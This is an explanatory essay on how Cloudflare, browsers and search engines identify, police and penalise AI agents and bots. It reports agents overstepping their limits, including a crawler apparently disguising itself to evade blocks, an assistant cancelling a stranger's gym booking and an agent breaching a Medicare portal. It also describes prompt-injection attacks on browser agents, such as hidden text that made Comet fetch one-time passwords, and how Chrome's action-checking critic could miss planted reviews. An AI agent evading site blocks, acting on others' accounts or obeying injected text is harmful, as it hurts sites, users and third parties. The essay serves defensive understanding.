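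These rules suited search crawlers better than agents. A crawler such as OpenAI's GPTBot does one job for one company, but a cloud browser does whatever its many customers ask. So in August 2025 Cloudflare added a class called signed agents. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the requirements: end users generally direct the agent, the platform it runs on signs its requests, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy for signed agents. The first members were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

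Lee illustrates the difference with two Cloudflare products. Customers use Browser Rendering to run remote browsers for their own purposes, so it counted as a signed agent rather than a verified bot. URL Scanner runs on top of Browser Rendering, but Cloudflare directs its traffic and gives it a separate signature, so it qualified as a verified bot.

Cloudflare merged the classes on 1 July 2026. It now calls every agent in them verified and labels each agent "Direct" if a single operator controls it, or "Intermediary" if many end users can. The distinction matters because a site may trust an operator without trusting everyone who uses its agent. Cloudflare is also experimenting with sending sites information about the end user.

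A service can lose its place if its traffic doesn't match its declared purpose, if it adds addresses that other services also use, if it leaves security holes unpatched, or if an attacker takes over its addresses. Removal in the last case is harsh on the operator, but the sites receiving the traffic need protection whoever is to blame.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that the programme works in practice but objects to its central control. It says that applicants need a certain volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes inactive entries and restores them when traffic returns. If so, a new operator with a well-behaved agent may have too little traffic to qualify. A later copy of Cloudflare's *Verified bots* says that the dashboard doesn't show why an application was rejected and tells applicants to contact support.

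### How Perplexity lost its verified status

The best-known removal from the list is Perplexity's. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) says the case began with complaints from customers. They had excluded Perplexity in robots.txt and written firewall rules against its two declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. They could see that the rules blocked those crawlers, but Perplexity was still getting their content.

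Cloudflare bought several new domains and put pages on them. The domains had not been indexed by any search engine or publicised. Their robots.txt files disallowed all bots, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. Cloudflare then asked Perplexity's AI about each domain, and it gave detailed answers about the pages' contents.

Cloudflare reported that when Perplexity's declared crawler was blocked, requests arrived from a program disguised as Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from changing IP addresses and networks, outside Perplexity's published address range. Across its customers' sites, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared crawler and 3 to 6 million from the disguised one, which it identified using machine learning and network signals.

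Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, read the robots.txt instruction not to crawl and stopped. When Cloudflare removed that instruction and showed the fetcher a block page, it stopped again, and no other crawler came in its place.

On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare published these results, took Perplexity off the verified list and added the disguised crawler to a blocking rule that even its free customers could use. The older signals had still been of some use, since Cloudflare's system had classed all the disguised traffic it observed as automated, and none of that traffic had passed Cloudflare's challenges.

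Daring Fireball (2025) reported that Perplexity accused Cloudflare of incompetence, seeking publicity and obscuring its methods. According to *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*, Perplexity said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed 3 to 6 million daily requests from Browserbase to it, and that it used Browserbase, a cloud browser, only "occasionally". Perplexity's main argument, as Fast Company Middle East summarised it, was that an agent acting on a specific request should be able to reach anything its user could.

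The point about Browserbase could undermine Cloudflare's traffic figures, but it doesn't explain the test result. Perplexity learned what was on pages that it could hardly have heard about from anyone else, and it did so while its declared crawlers were blocked. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it had an interest in the result, but the test was well designed.

Perplexity fetched pages in the test because Cloudflare's staff had asked about those sites, so the test can't settle whether robots.txt, which was written for crawlers, should apply to fetches made for a user. That is a reasonable question, but it is much harder to justify changing a user agent or IP address after a firewall has refused a request. ChatGPT was also fetching pages for a user, and it stopped when it was refused.

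If Browserbase had been signing its requests, Cloudflare could have told them apart from other requests, which would have resolved part of the dispute. Cloudflare still wouldn't have known which ones Browserbase was making for Perplexity. Browserbase joined the first group of signed agents later that month.

### From the operator to the user

A site that can identify only an agent's platform can't block one misbehaving user without also blocking people who, in Cloudflare's words, "just want to order pizza".

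For sites with accounts, Cloudflare offers Hashed User IDs, which Lee describes in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*. When someone logs in, Cloudflare uses a hash function to turn the username into a string that doesn't reveal it. The same username on the same site always produces the same string, and Cloudflare doesn't store the username as part of the service. If one account places four hundred orders overnight through a popular agent, the shop can block that account's ID without blocking the agent's other users. Cloudflare has since added a dashboard for investigating an ID's activity over time, described in *Follow the thread* (2026).

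The IDs differ from site to site, so shops can't use them to follow a person around the web, but someone banned from one shop also has a clean record at the next. A new username on the same site gets a new ID too. Lee replies that attackers can change addresses with no effort, while convincing new accounts take work to create. That's probably right for shops that check new accounts carefully. The IDs don't help on pages that anyone can read without logging in.

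On 5 November 2026 Cloudflare announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to develop wider standards for this. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes the paper behind it, which Cloudflare published the same day. The paper starts from the Intermediation Principle, under which users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent stands between them. A site should be able to recognise and serve a customer who sends an agent, and hold that customer to account. The agent and its operator should be accountable too, because an agent can do things that no person could.

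Cloudflare argues that sites can't avoid the problem by refusing intermediaries. A site could once ask visitors to switch off their VPN, but that stops working if most visitors arrive through agents. The paper concentrates on hosted agents, sets out four levels of user identity, and includes a promise to take the work to standards bodies. Cloudflare did not name the coalition's members, so it is unclear whether the operators that would have to supply the identity information have agreed to.

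Academics had already proposed more detailed identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggested giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and letting anyone who deals with that instance look up information about it. The paper considered this most worthwhile for systems that could have a large effect, such as those that make payments or contact people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) included such IDs in a larger set of tools. One tool would bind an agent to a legally responsible person or company, and another would certify claims about the agent's behaviour. A site could then require a certificate without asking who is responsible for the agent.

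*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a signed credential that contains the agent's identity, information about the user, and the permissions the user has granted, including any limits on them.

The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list shows how these methods differ. With Web Bot Auth, the gym would have known which company ran the assistant, if a company did. With an instance ID, the gym could have stopped that one assistant and reported it. Binding would have led to the man using it. A delegation credential might have prevented the harm, because the booking system could have checked whether the man had given the assistant permission to cancel anything. But no credential would have fixed the flaw in the booking system that let one customer cancel another's place.

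More detailed credentials also expose more about the user. In Flanagan's example, someone asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in that transaction needs all of this information, but someone may be able to piece it together if the agent uses the same identifier across sites.

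### Accountability without names

Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which access to the web can have only two of decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. If this holds, this tension is unavoidable, but the trilemma is an unproven rule of thumb, and Cloudflare itself is trying to get around it.

Privacy Pass is the main tool so far for checking visitors without tracking them. A visitor passes a check, such as a puzzle, and an issuer gives the visitor's browser a batch of tokens. The browser later sends one to a site as proof that the visitor passed, and the cryptography prevents anyone from linking the token to the visitor's other visits. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day.

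The tokens do little to stop an agent that starts misbehaving after receiving them. If an issuer gives an agent a hundred tokens and the agent causes trouble after using two, nobody can cancel the other ninety-eight. A site also has no way to tell an issuer that visitors with its tokens are misbehaving. Newer designs are meant to fix some of these problems. With Anonymous Credit Tokens, a program could prove that it has a good history with a service without revealing which user it is. Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are working with Cloudflare on a related protocol for recognising people and authorised agents without logins or tracking, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*.

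In principle, a site could then punish an agent without knowing whose it is, by taking away its good standing. This fails if any issuer will give new credentials to anyone, because a blocked agent can sign up again. But if sites trust only a few strict issuers, those issuers become chokepoints, and the system is no longer decentralised in any useful sense. Cloudflare wants many issuers, with sites free to stop trusting the careless ones, but admits that it doesn't yet fully know how to build this.

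Cloudflare also acknowledges the danger that sites could start to demand proof that a visitor owns an approved device, since a system that can prove a visitor solved a puzzle can prove that too. Cloudflare's test is whether anyone can still build a device or browser and use it to reach the web. The company says the work should stop if approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only proof that sites accept.

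### How many agents identify themselves

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for the share of AI agents that sign their requests. Edge Network, which sells bot detection, says adoption of Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing requests, is early and uneven. It says Google signs requests from its AI browsing agent but not from its search crawler. Sites can easily count signed requests, but they can't tell what share of all agent requests these make up, because many unsigned ones look like they come from people.

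If Cloudflare's 2025 figures are right, roughly 11 to 23 per cent of Perplexity's requests were disguised. Perplexity disputes that the disguised requests were its own.

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) expects signed agents and unrecognised local ones to exist side by side. He recommends checking credentials where they exist and limiting what any visitor can do, with measures such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person before an unusual or irreversible step, a receipt, and a way to undo the action. These measures protect a site from agents it has failed to recognise, and from people too.

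### Detecting harm among harmless traffic

A site can also look for harmful conduct directly, whoever is behind it. Lee's example is one account used from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. Other warning signs are a password from a known leak or a new account with a throwaway email address. In one week Cloudflare's systems flagged an average of 6.9 billion suspicious login attempts a day, though some of these will have come from people who had forgotten their passwords.

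When harmful sessions are rare, even a very good detector can be wrong about most of the sessions it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that a network handles 10 million agent sessions a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, or 1,000 in total. A detector that catches 95 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones would flag 950 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones (false positives). Only about 9 per cent of its flags would be right.

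| Illustration: one day, 10 million sessions | 0.1% false positives | 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 9% | about 90% |

Cutting false positives a hundredfold raises the share of correct flags to about 90 per cent. Catching more harmful sessions would hardly change that share. If a detector caught all 1,000 harmful sessions but kept the original rate of false positives, only about 9 per cent of its flags would be correct, because harmless sessions are so common that even a small error rate on them can produce more false flags than correct ones.

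The same arithmetic is a reason to look where harm is concentrated. If 1 in 100 sessions on a password-reset page is harmful, about 90 per cent of the original detector's flags there will be correct.

A site could also run a second check on the sessions it has flagged. If that check cleared 99 of every 100 harmless sessions, about 100 harmless ones would remain flagged. But this assumes the two checks make different mistakes. Both may flag a blind customer who uses an agent to navigate a shop, and may flag the same customer again the next day.

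The damage also depends on what happens after a flag. With the original detector, asking for confirmation would delay about 10,000 harmless users by a few seconds each day, but closing their accounts would be a much worse mistake.

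## Browser warnings and controls

Browser makers already act on flags like these. Their main tool is a blocklist, a shared list of addresses to block or warn about. Google started the best-known one, Safe Browsing, in 2005 to warn people about phishing, in which a fake page tricks visitors into giving away a password or other personal data. Google says Safe Browsing now helps protect more than five billion devices.

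Chrome, Safari and Firefox all use Google's list of unsafe sites, while Microsoft Edge uses Microsoft's own, called SmartScreen. *ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) puts these browsers' combined share of usage at 93.3 per cent. A site that depends on visitors could therefore lose most of them if it appears on both lists.

### How a site gets onto the list

Google examines billions of web addresses a day and finds thousands of new unsafe sites. Many are legitimate sites that attackers have broken into. People can also report a page through a public form, but Mäkelä (2026) complained in *First try at site submission always fails* that the form rejected every first attempt and lost some of the answers.

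Google sorts what it finds into three main categories. Malware is software designed to harm a device or its users. Unwanted software is milder and includes programs that change a browser's homepage without asking. Social engineering covers phishing and other tricks that get people to do something they wouldn't do if they knew who was behind it. Google also checks whether a site used to host legitimate content, to distinguish hijacked sites from those that were malicious from the start. It then adds the site's address to the list.

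### How a browser checks an address

Safe Browsing compares short codes instead of having the browser send Google every address in plain text, which would give Google the user's whole browsing history.

Google's *URLs and Hashing* describes the first steps. The browser puts the address into a standard form, then combines up to five versions of the site's name with up to six versions of the path to produce up to 30 "expressions". The address www.shop.example/sale/shoes.html produces six: the name with and without "www", each followed by the full path, the /sale/ folder or nothing. Google can therefore list a single page, a folder or an entire site, and the browser will recognise any of them.

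The browser then runs each expression through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 32 random-looking bytes, called its hash. The same text always produces the same hash. The browser's copy of the blocklist contains only the beginning of each listed hash, most often the first four bytes, according to Google's *Local Database*.

Four bytes can take 2³² different values, or about 4.29 billion. Suppose the list has 4.3 million entries, each with a different four-byte prefix. The chance that a harmless expression matches one of them by accident is about 0.1 per cent:

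4,300,000 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.001

The chance of a false match is higher for a whole address, because the browser checks several expressions for each one. It is about 0.6 per cent with six expressions and about 3 per cent with the maximum of 30. If each of these matches set off a warning, people would see false alarms every day.

The browser sends the matching four bytes to Google, which returns the full hash of every listed expression that begins with them. The browser shows a warning only if all 32 bytes match. An accidental match on 32 bytes is too unlikely to matter in practice. Google learns only the four bytes, which many addresses share, so it can't tell for certain which page the person was opening.

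The second query rules out accidental matches, but it can't correct errors in the list. A harmless shop that Google has listed by mistake will still match on all 32 bytes.

If the hash of a popular address happened to start with a listed prefix, browsers would send millions of pointless queries. To prevent this, Google sometimes sends browsers a longer prefix (*Hash prefix computation*, Google developer forum thread, 2017).

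### The real-time check

A list stored on the user's device is always slightly out of date. Firefox downloads its list every 30 minutes, according to *How Safe Browsing works in Firefox*, and Chrome used to update its copy every 30 to 60 minutes. But Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (2024) reports that most unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes, so a site could steal passwords and disappear between updates. The list had also grown too large for some devices.

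In March 2024 Chrome therefore began checking a list on Google's servers by default. It still keeps the old blocklist on the device, along with a list of addresses that are probably safe. If an address is on the safe list, Chrome checks it only against the local blocklist. Otherwise, Chrome computes the four-byte prefixes, encrypts them and sends them to a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company.

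The relay removes the user's IP address and other identifying details, then forwards the encrypted prefixes to Google along with those of many other Chrome users. Google decrypts them and returns the full hashes of any listed addresses that match, and Chrome makes the final comparison itself. Fastly can see who sent the prefixes but can't decrypt them, so neither company alone can link them to a user. This privacy depends on the relay being a third party that does not collude with Google, which Google's *Overview* requires.

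The older system allowed any address missing from the local blocklist, while the new one checks any address missing from the safe list. If the browser can't reach the server, it goes back to the local blocklist, according to Google's *Real Time Mode*. A repost on Vulners quotes Google as expecting the new check to block 25 per cent more phishing attempts.

Even a real-time check can only detect sites that Google has already confirmed as unsafe. Chrome's optional Enhanced mode sends Google more information so that its models can assess pages that haven't been listed yet. Users who choose it give up some privacy for better protection.

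### The warning and the site's owner

When an address is on the list, Chrome covers the page with a full-screen warning. Blocking the page seems to make the warning more effective. *Oh, sh\*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024), a study of suspicious emails in virtual reality headsets, cites earlier research in which a full-page browser warning kept more people away from phishing sites than a banner in an email program did. The study also reports an average success rate for phishing emails of close to 20 per cent over the years. Neither result measures what share of people click through Chrome's warning.

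Site owners often learn of a hijacking from the browser warning too. In an older survey of more than 600 people whose sites had been hijacked, 49 per cent found out when a browser warned them about their own site. Only 6 per cent found out through their own monitoring.

That survey comes from *Remedying Web Hijacking* (2016), the largest study of what happens next. Li, Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google, followed 760,935 hijackings between July 2014 and June 2015. Safe Browsing detected some of these, and a separate system that protects search results detected the rest. All site owners got some kind of alert, but only those registered with Search Console, Google's service for website owners, could get a direct message with examples of the harmful code.

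| Alerts about the hijacked site | Share cleaned up |
|---|---|
| Warning in search results only | 43.4% |
| Browser and search warnings, plus an email to the domain's listed contact | 54.6% |
| Search warning and a direct Search Console message | 76.8% |
| Browser and search warnings and a direct Search Console message | 82.4% |

Direct messages also shortened the clean-up. Among sites that Safe Browsing had flagged and whose owners asked for a review, half of those that recovered did so within three days if the owner had received a direct message, and within eight days if not.

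The study had no true control group, because Google never left an owner entirely without notice. Owners who register with Search Console may also be more skilled than others. Li and colleagues checked for this by looking at registered owners who happened not to receive a message. After two weeks, 28.4 per cent of these owners' Safe Browsing cases were clean, compared with 24.3 per cent for unregistered owners. Skill therefore explains only a small part of the higher cleanup rate among owners who received messages.

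Google removes a site from the list when it finds that the harmful content is gone. At the time of the study, Safe Browsing rescanned a site only after 14 days, but the owner could ask for a review sooner. About 31 per cent of owners of sites flagged by Safe Browsing did so, and 86 per cent of the sites they submitted passed at the first attempt. A warning can drive customers away long after the hijacker has moved on, and some owners asked Google to wait a week before showing one, which would have left visitors unprotected during that week.

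Many owners had removed the harmful code without fixing the vulnerability that let the attacker in. Within 30 days of clean-up, attackers again hijacked 6.0 per cent of the Safe Browsing sites and 22.3 per cent of the sites flagged by the search system.

These figures are more than ten years old, and hijacking methods have changed. Reaching someone who can fix the problem probably still helps, and it should help with agents too. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach, for instance, was delayed in an inbox for public tip-offs.

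### How much the list misses

The best recent measurement comes from Kaur and colleagues, who built an AI system that investigates suspicious websites. From 1 to 28 October 2026, they ran it on a public stream of newly certified domains. Of the 552,809 sites they could open, the system flagged 4,054, and people confirmed 4,042 of these as scams. The researchers then visited each scam site in Chrome, with Enhanced protection on, until a warning appeared or seven days had passed.

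Chrome showed warnings for 16.3 per cent of the sites at first and 33.0 per cent by the end of the week. SmartScreen's share rose from 15.2 to 31.3 per cent. The researchers had reported every site to Google and Microsoft, which probably raised the later figures, though Google credited their reports in only 83 cases.

The list was first built to catch sites that try to steal login details, and Chrome's initial warnings covered 44.1 per cent of those sites but only 7.9 per cent of other scam sites, such as fake shops and bogus investments. The median time to a warning was about 30 hours for sites impersonating banks and about four days for fraudulent shops.

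These sites lasted far longer than ten minutes, and more than half were still online after a week. That doesn't necessarily contradict Google's claim, because the system could only investigate sites that were still up when it reached them. The test also measured time from when the researchers' own tool spotted a site, so a low initial score partly shows that their tool was quicker.

An earlier and more widely discussed figure had much weaker evidence behind it. In a report for February 2026, Norn Labs, which makes a phishing detector, said that Safe Browsing had missed 84 per cent of confirmed phishing sites, but the sample was only 254 sites. Critics on the forum Hacker News pointed out that Norn's own automatic scan had wrongly flagged six of the nine legitimate sites in its test, and that its deeper scan had flagged all nine. These false alarms matter because a detector can catch every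 phishing site by flagging every site it scans.

jdup7 (2026), in *Google Safe Browsing missed 84% of confirmed phishing sites*, replied for Norn that the nine were unusually hard cases, because someone had already reported them as suspicious. jdup7 also accepted that the result depended on timing, since Safe Browsing catches almost nothing when an attack begins and more as time passes.

The 84 per cent is almost identical to Chrome's initial miss rate in the October study, but the match is partly a coincidence. Most of the sites in that study were not built to steal passwords, and Chrome missed about 56 per cent of those that were.

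*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) compared blocklists and found that the fastest, kept by the anti-phishing industry group APWG, had a median detection time of 42.4 days. This figure probably includes time when a domain sat unused, so it isn't comparable with the hours reported in the October study.

### What the list can do about agents

The list records addresses, so it can include a site whether a person or an agent built it. If an agent sets up a fake ticket shop, Google can list the shop and browsers will warn its customers. The delay is a serious weakness, because if Chrome takes four days to warn about a fraudulent shop, an agent that can build a new one every day will usually have one open that Chrome doesn't warn about yet.

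The list doesn't help when an agent attacks someone else's site. Suppose the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal had been using Chrome. Chrome would have looked up the portal's address, which was safe to visit. Listing the portal would have punished the victim by scaring away the public.

The same lookup could in principle work in the other direction, with a website checking an agent's signing key against a list of keys used by agents that had caused trouble elsewhere. But this check would catch only agents that sign their requests and keep the same key.

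The list could more easily cover pages that attack visiting agents. These pages use prompt injection, which means they hide instructions that an agent then obeys. A model reads both the user's request and the page as text, so it may mistake part of the page for an order. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by Brave, a competing browser maker, against Perplexity's Comet. Brave's researchers hid instructions in white text on a white background. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, it went to the user's email and fetched one-time passwords.

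The same-origin policy stops code on one site from reading data on another. An AI agent can get around it by reading a message on one site and typing it into the next, as its user could. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) tested for this and concluded that the policy no longer prevents unauthorised transfers between sites when an agent is browsing.

How often the attacks succeed depends heavily on the agent and the trick. On a test platform, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) got a browser agent running GPT-5.2 to follow planted instructions in 24.8 per cent of attempts. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) tested commercial products on a page of reviews, some of which contained text designed to exploit a model's caution about safety and make the agent recommend the attacker's listing. Edge's Copilot and Brave's assistant recommended it in all 20 trials, Comet in 60 per cent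 and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20 per cent. Plain instructions worked every time on Brave, in 20 per cent of trials on Edge and never on the other two. These figures are rough because they come from one page and 20 trials for each attack.

Attackers don't seem to be using prompt injection much yet. Google searched an archive of public web pages, which takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, for typical injected phrases. Most matches were harmless, often because the page was an article about prompt injection. The genuine cases included pranks and attempts to make assistants promote a business. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude. The number of malicious cases grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, so the search may have missed many cases.

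Some of the injected text came from sites trying to keep agents away. One site sent agents to a page that never finished loading, perhaps to waste their resources. A browser or search engine would have to decide whether that counts as an attack or as a crude form of robots.txt.

Google's published categories describe tricks played on people, so it isn't clear whether a page that fools only agents belongs on the list. Adding such a page would be reasonable if its owner planted the instructions that fool agents. If a stranger left them in a shop's reviews, a warning would hurt the shop, so asking the owner to delete the review would usually be better.

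### Chrome's controls on its own agent

A browser maker has much more power over an agent it builds into its own browser. Google's model Gemini can act as an agent inside Chrome, which makes Google the agent's developer, its operator and the browser maker. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several layers of control around the agent.

The first limits which sites the agent can use. Suppose someone asks Gemini to find a recipe and order the ingredients. A separate component decides which sites the task requires. It might let the agent only read the recipe site, but both read and click on the supermarket's. If the recipe page contains an advert from a third site, Chrome doesn't show the advert to the model. The agent needs approval to add another site, and it can't open a web address it has made up unless the address is already public. Otherwise,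 a hidden instruction could make it send the user's private data to an attacker by putting the data in an address. The original version of this control tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks each action before it happens. It receives a short description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't influence the critic directly. If the action doesn't serve the user's request, the critic blocks it and prompts the first model to plan again. After repeated failures, the agent can hand the task back to the user.

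Chrome's agent also needs the user's permission before it visits a banking or medical site on Google's list, and before it signs in with a saved password, which Chrome does not share with the model. It is also meant to ask for confirmation before it buys something, sends a message or does anything else with serious consequences. Another program checks every page for prompt injection and can stop the agent from following any injected instructions.

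Google Cloud describes the same critic and site limits in Chrome auto browse, a later version of the feature. Google tests the defences with automated attacks and can send fixes to users quickly through Chrome updates. It also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious security flaws. Parker gives no figures for how often attacks still succeed. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) doesn't expect a permanent fix because the attacks keep changing.

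The layers look strongest against an agent hijacked into doing something unrelated to its task. If a recipe page contained an instruction for Gemini to open the user's email, the email site would be outside the agreed set and the critic could easily reject the action as unrelated. The layers are probably weaker against planted reviews like those in *Voluntary Servitude*, which did not test Chrome's agent. A user who asks for a recommended tour will get one, so the result matches the request, and a critic that can't see the page can't detect that a fake review influenced the choice.

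These controls would also do little to protect other people from an agent that goes too far in helping its user. The assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list was on the right site, and the removal served its user's request to move up. A critic that checks only whether an action serves the user might well have approved it. A confirmation step could have caught it, but the decision would have fallen to the user, who stood to gain. A critic could be built to consider the interests of the site and its other customers too, which would make it much more useful for enforcement.

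### Agents from other companies

Google can't impose these controls on a rival's browser. Perplexity decides what Comet's agent may do, and the results for the four commercial products suggest that companies' protections differ a good deal. If a rival's browser uses Safe Browsing, its users still benefit from the list, but it covers only the sites they visit, not what the agent does there.

A rival's agent can also control an ordinary copy of Chrome from outside, and Chrome's warnings still appear. Kaur and colleagues recorded the warnings while operating Chrome with Playwright, a tool for automating browsers. But a warning written for people stops an agent only if the agent's software treats it as a reason to stop. The critic and the site limits supervise Gemini's planning, so they don't apply to an outside agent, which plans elsewhere and sends Chrome only the resulting clicks.

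Google could make Chrome refuse all outside control, but that would also block security researchers and companies that test their own websites. It would give Gemini an advantage over competing agents, and a determined wrongdoer could avoid Chrome.

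## Search demotion and removal

A search engine can act before a browser does by making a page hard to find, and the person searching sees no sign that anything is missing. A browser warning appears only when someone tries to open the page.

A search engine can demote a site by ranking it lower, or remove it from the index, the collection of pages the engine draws its results from. Someone who searches for a demoted site by name may still find it, but a removed site won't appear at all. At Google, software makes most of these decisions. Staff make the rest, and Google calls their penalties manual actions.

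### Automatic penalties

Google's spam detection system, SpamBrain, uses machine learning, and Google refreshes it through announced spam updates. One update ran from 18 to 21 August 2026 (Google, *August 2026 spam update*, 2026). *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes it as aimed at AI articles that sites had mass-produced to rank well. Site owners get no notice of an automatic demotion, according to *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026), so an owner whose traffic collapsed that week probably had to guess the reason from the date.

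Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers content shown to people in the EU, reports that Google took 38,983,482 spam actions against whole domains in Search between January and June 2025. People detected 89,564 of these cases, about 0.2 per cent, and automated systems detected the rest.

Google puts the typical precision of its automated spam detection at about 99 per cent but doesn't explain how it measured this. At that rate, 99 of every 100 sites it flags are spam. If the figure held across all the automated actions, Google penalised nearly 390,000 domains by mistake in six months, and their owners may never have found out why their visitors disappeared.

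Google also removes individual pages without penalising the rest of the site. In the same six months it removed 2.4 billion web addresses over copyright and other intellectual property issues, and 528,380 over scams or fraud.

Microsoft publishes much less about its search engine, Bing. Its *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026 gives no count of demotions. Microsoft says the owners of the sites Bing indexes are not "recipients of the service" under the EU's law.

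### A manual action from start to finish

Google may now use spam reports from users to take manual action against a site. For example, Google's software may miss ten thousand AI-written hotel guides that add nothing to what other sites offer, but a rival or an annoyed reader can report the travel site that published them. According to Search Engine Land's *Google spam reports can trigger manual actions*, the site's owner may receive the text of the report verbatim.

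A human reviewer at Google then decides whether the pages break its spam policies. If they do, Google sends the owner a notice through Search Console. According to Google's *Manual actions report*, the notice includes the type of violation and the pattern of affected addresses, such as everything under /hotels/. The violation here would probably be "major spam problems", a category that includes mass-produced pages and cloaking (showing search engines one page and visitors another).

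The owner has to fix every affected page, because Google won't partially restore a site to the results if only some pages are fixed. The owner then selects "Request Review" and submits a reconsideration request, which should explain the problem, describe the repairs and document the outcome. For major spam problems, Google asks for examples of bad content removed and good content added. Most reviews take days or weeks. If the reviewer is satisfied, Google revokes the manual action.

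In its spam policies, Google tells site owners to exclude mass-produced pages from Search, which they usually do by adding a "noindex" instruction to the page. But owners asking for a review have to make sure that noindex isn't blocking the affected pages. Deleting the guides would avoid this conflict.

If Google removed the travel site from Search through a manual action, the site could lose its advertising income and its ability to advertise through Google, as well as its free visitors. Rijo reports that Google's publisher rules bar Google ads from pages that violate the spam policies. Since December 2024, Google has also rejected ads that lead to destinations it has removed from Search in this way.

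If a large share of the sites on a free hosting service are spam, Google may act against the whole service, including its innocent sites. An agent that opens hundreds of free blogs could therefore harm other people who use the same host.

Some penalties also depend on where the searcher is. Google's site reputation policy covers third-party content that a well-ranked site publishes mainly so that the content ranks higher, such as payday-loan reviews on an educational site. Google does not apply manual actions under this policy to results shown in the European Economic Area. Perlman (2025) reported in *Google Says Latest EU Probe Attacks Anti-Spam Efforts* that regulators there have opened an investigation into one of Google's anti-spam practices.

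Bing seems to rely even more heavily on software. SEO-Day's *Bing* quotes Microsoft's Krishna Madhavan as saying that Bing doesn't impose one-off penalties and uses spam algorithms that work across its whole index. But Bing does reconsider individual sites. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Violation Of Webmaster Guidelines Email* (2021) reproduces an email in which Microsoft told a site owner that a "re-review" had confirmed the site's violation, and referred the owner to its general guidelines.

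### How Google treats AI-written pages

Google calls the travel site's offence scaled content abuse, which it defines as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The definition covers such content "no matter how it's created". Google's examples include using AI to produce pages that add no value, copying and rewording other sites, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are.

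The older rule depended on how a page was made. It prohibited automatically generated content, and in April 2022 Google's John Mueller said this included text from machine-learning tools. The rule became very hard to enforce once AI could write fluent text at almost no cost and a little editing could disguise it. In February 2023 Google said that appropriate use of AI was acceptable, and in March 2024 it introduced the current policy. This policy allows an agent to write a useful guide, and it also covers abuse that involves no AI, such as pages written by a team of freelancers.

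Google can't observe a publisher's motives, so it has to infer them from the pages. This makes the rule fairly easy to apply to agents. If a user asks an agent for "more visitors" and the agent fills a website with thousands of worthless articles, Google doesn't need to establish whether the user wanted that, because the volume and lack of value are visible on the site.

Rijo notes that Google has never disclosed how many pages or what publishing rate triggers the policy. This keeps spammers from staying just below the limit, but it also means honest publishers can't be sure they are safe.

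The best-known example predates the policy. In November 2023 the marketer Jake Ward boasted of an "SEO heist" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means improving a site's search ranking). Working for a startup called Causal, he had copied the list of pages on Exceljet, a spreadsheet tutorial site, and had AI write some 1,800 articles to match them. He put the resulting traffic at 3.6 million visits. Rijo reports that by mid-December Causal was getting only 190,000 visits, down from roughly 610,000 in early October. The drop is consistent with a demotion, but traffic figures alone can't prove that Google imposed one.

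### The counterfeit handbag study

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) tried to measure whether penalties hurt the business of counterfeit luxury goods sellers, which a count of penalties doesn't show. A fake handbag that cost $20 to make could sell for $250, so a high search ranking was worth a lot of money.

Sellers of counterfeit goods used "doorway" sites, many of them hacked, which ranked well in Google and sent visitors to a shop. For eight months, researchers searched Google daily for terms such as "cheap Louis Vuitton" and examined the top 100 results for each. They found 2.7 million results that led through 27,000 doorway domains to more than 7,400 counterfeit shops.

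Researchers estimated sales by placing test orders at the same shop some time apart and comparing the order numbers. If the first was number 1,000 and the second, a week later, was number 1,140, customers had started about 140 orders in between. This overstates sales, because some customers give up before paying, but it can show whether orders fell after a penalty.

Wang and colleagues found that demoting sites in search results or seizing their domains disrupted some counterfeit shops, but both methods were too slow and covered too few sites to undermine the trade.

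Google marked some search results with "This site may be hacked", but it usually labeled only the site's home page. The pages that sent shoppers to the counterfeiters were often deeper in the site and had no label. Anyone who did see the label could still click through without the full-page warning that Google used for malware.

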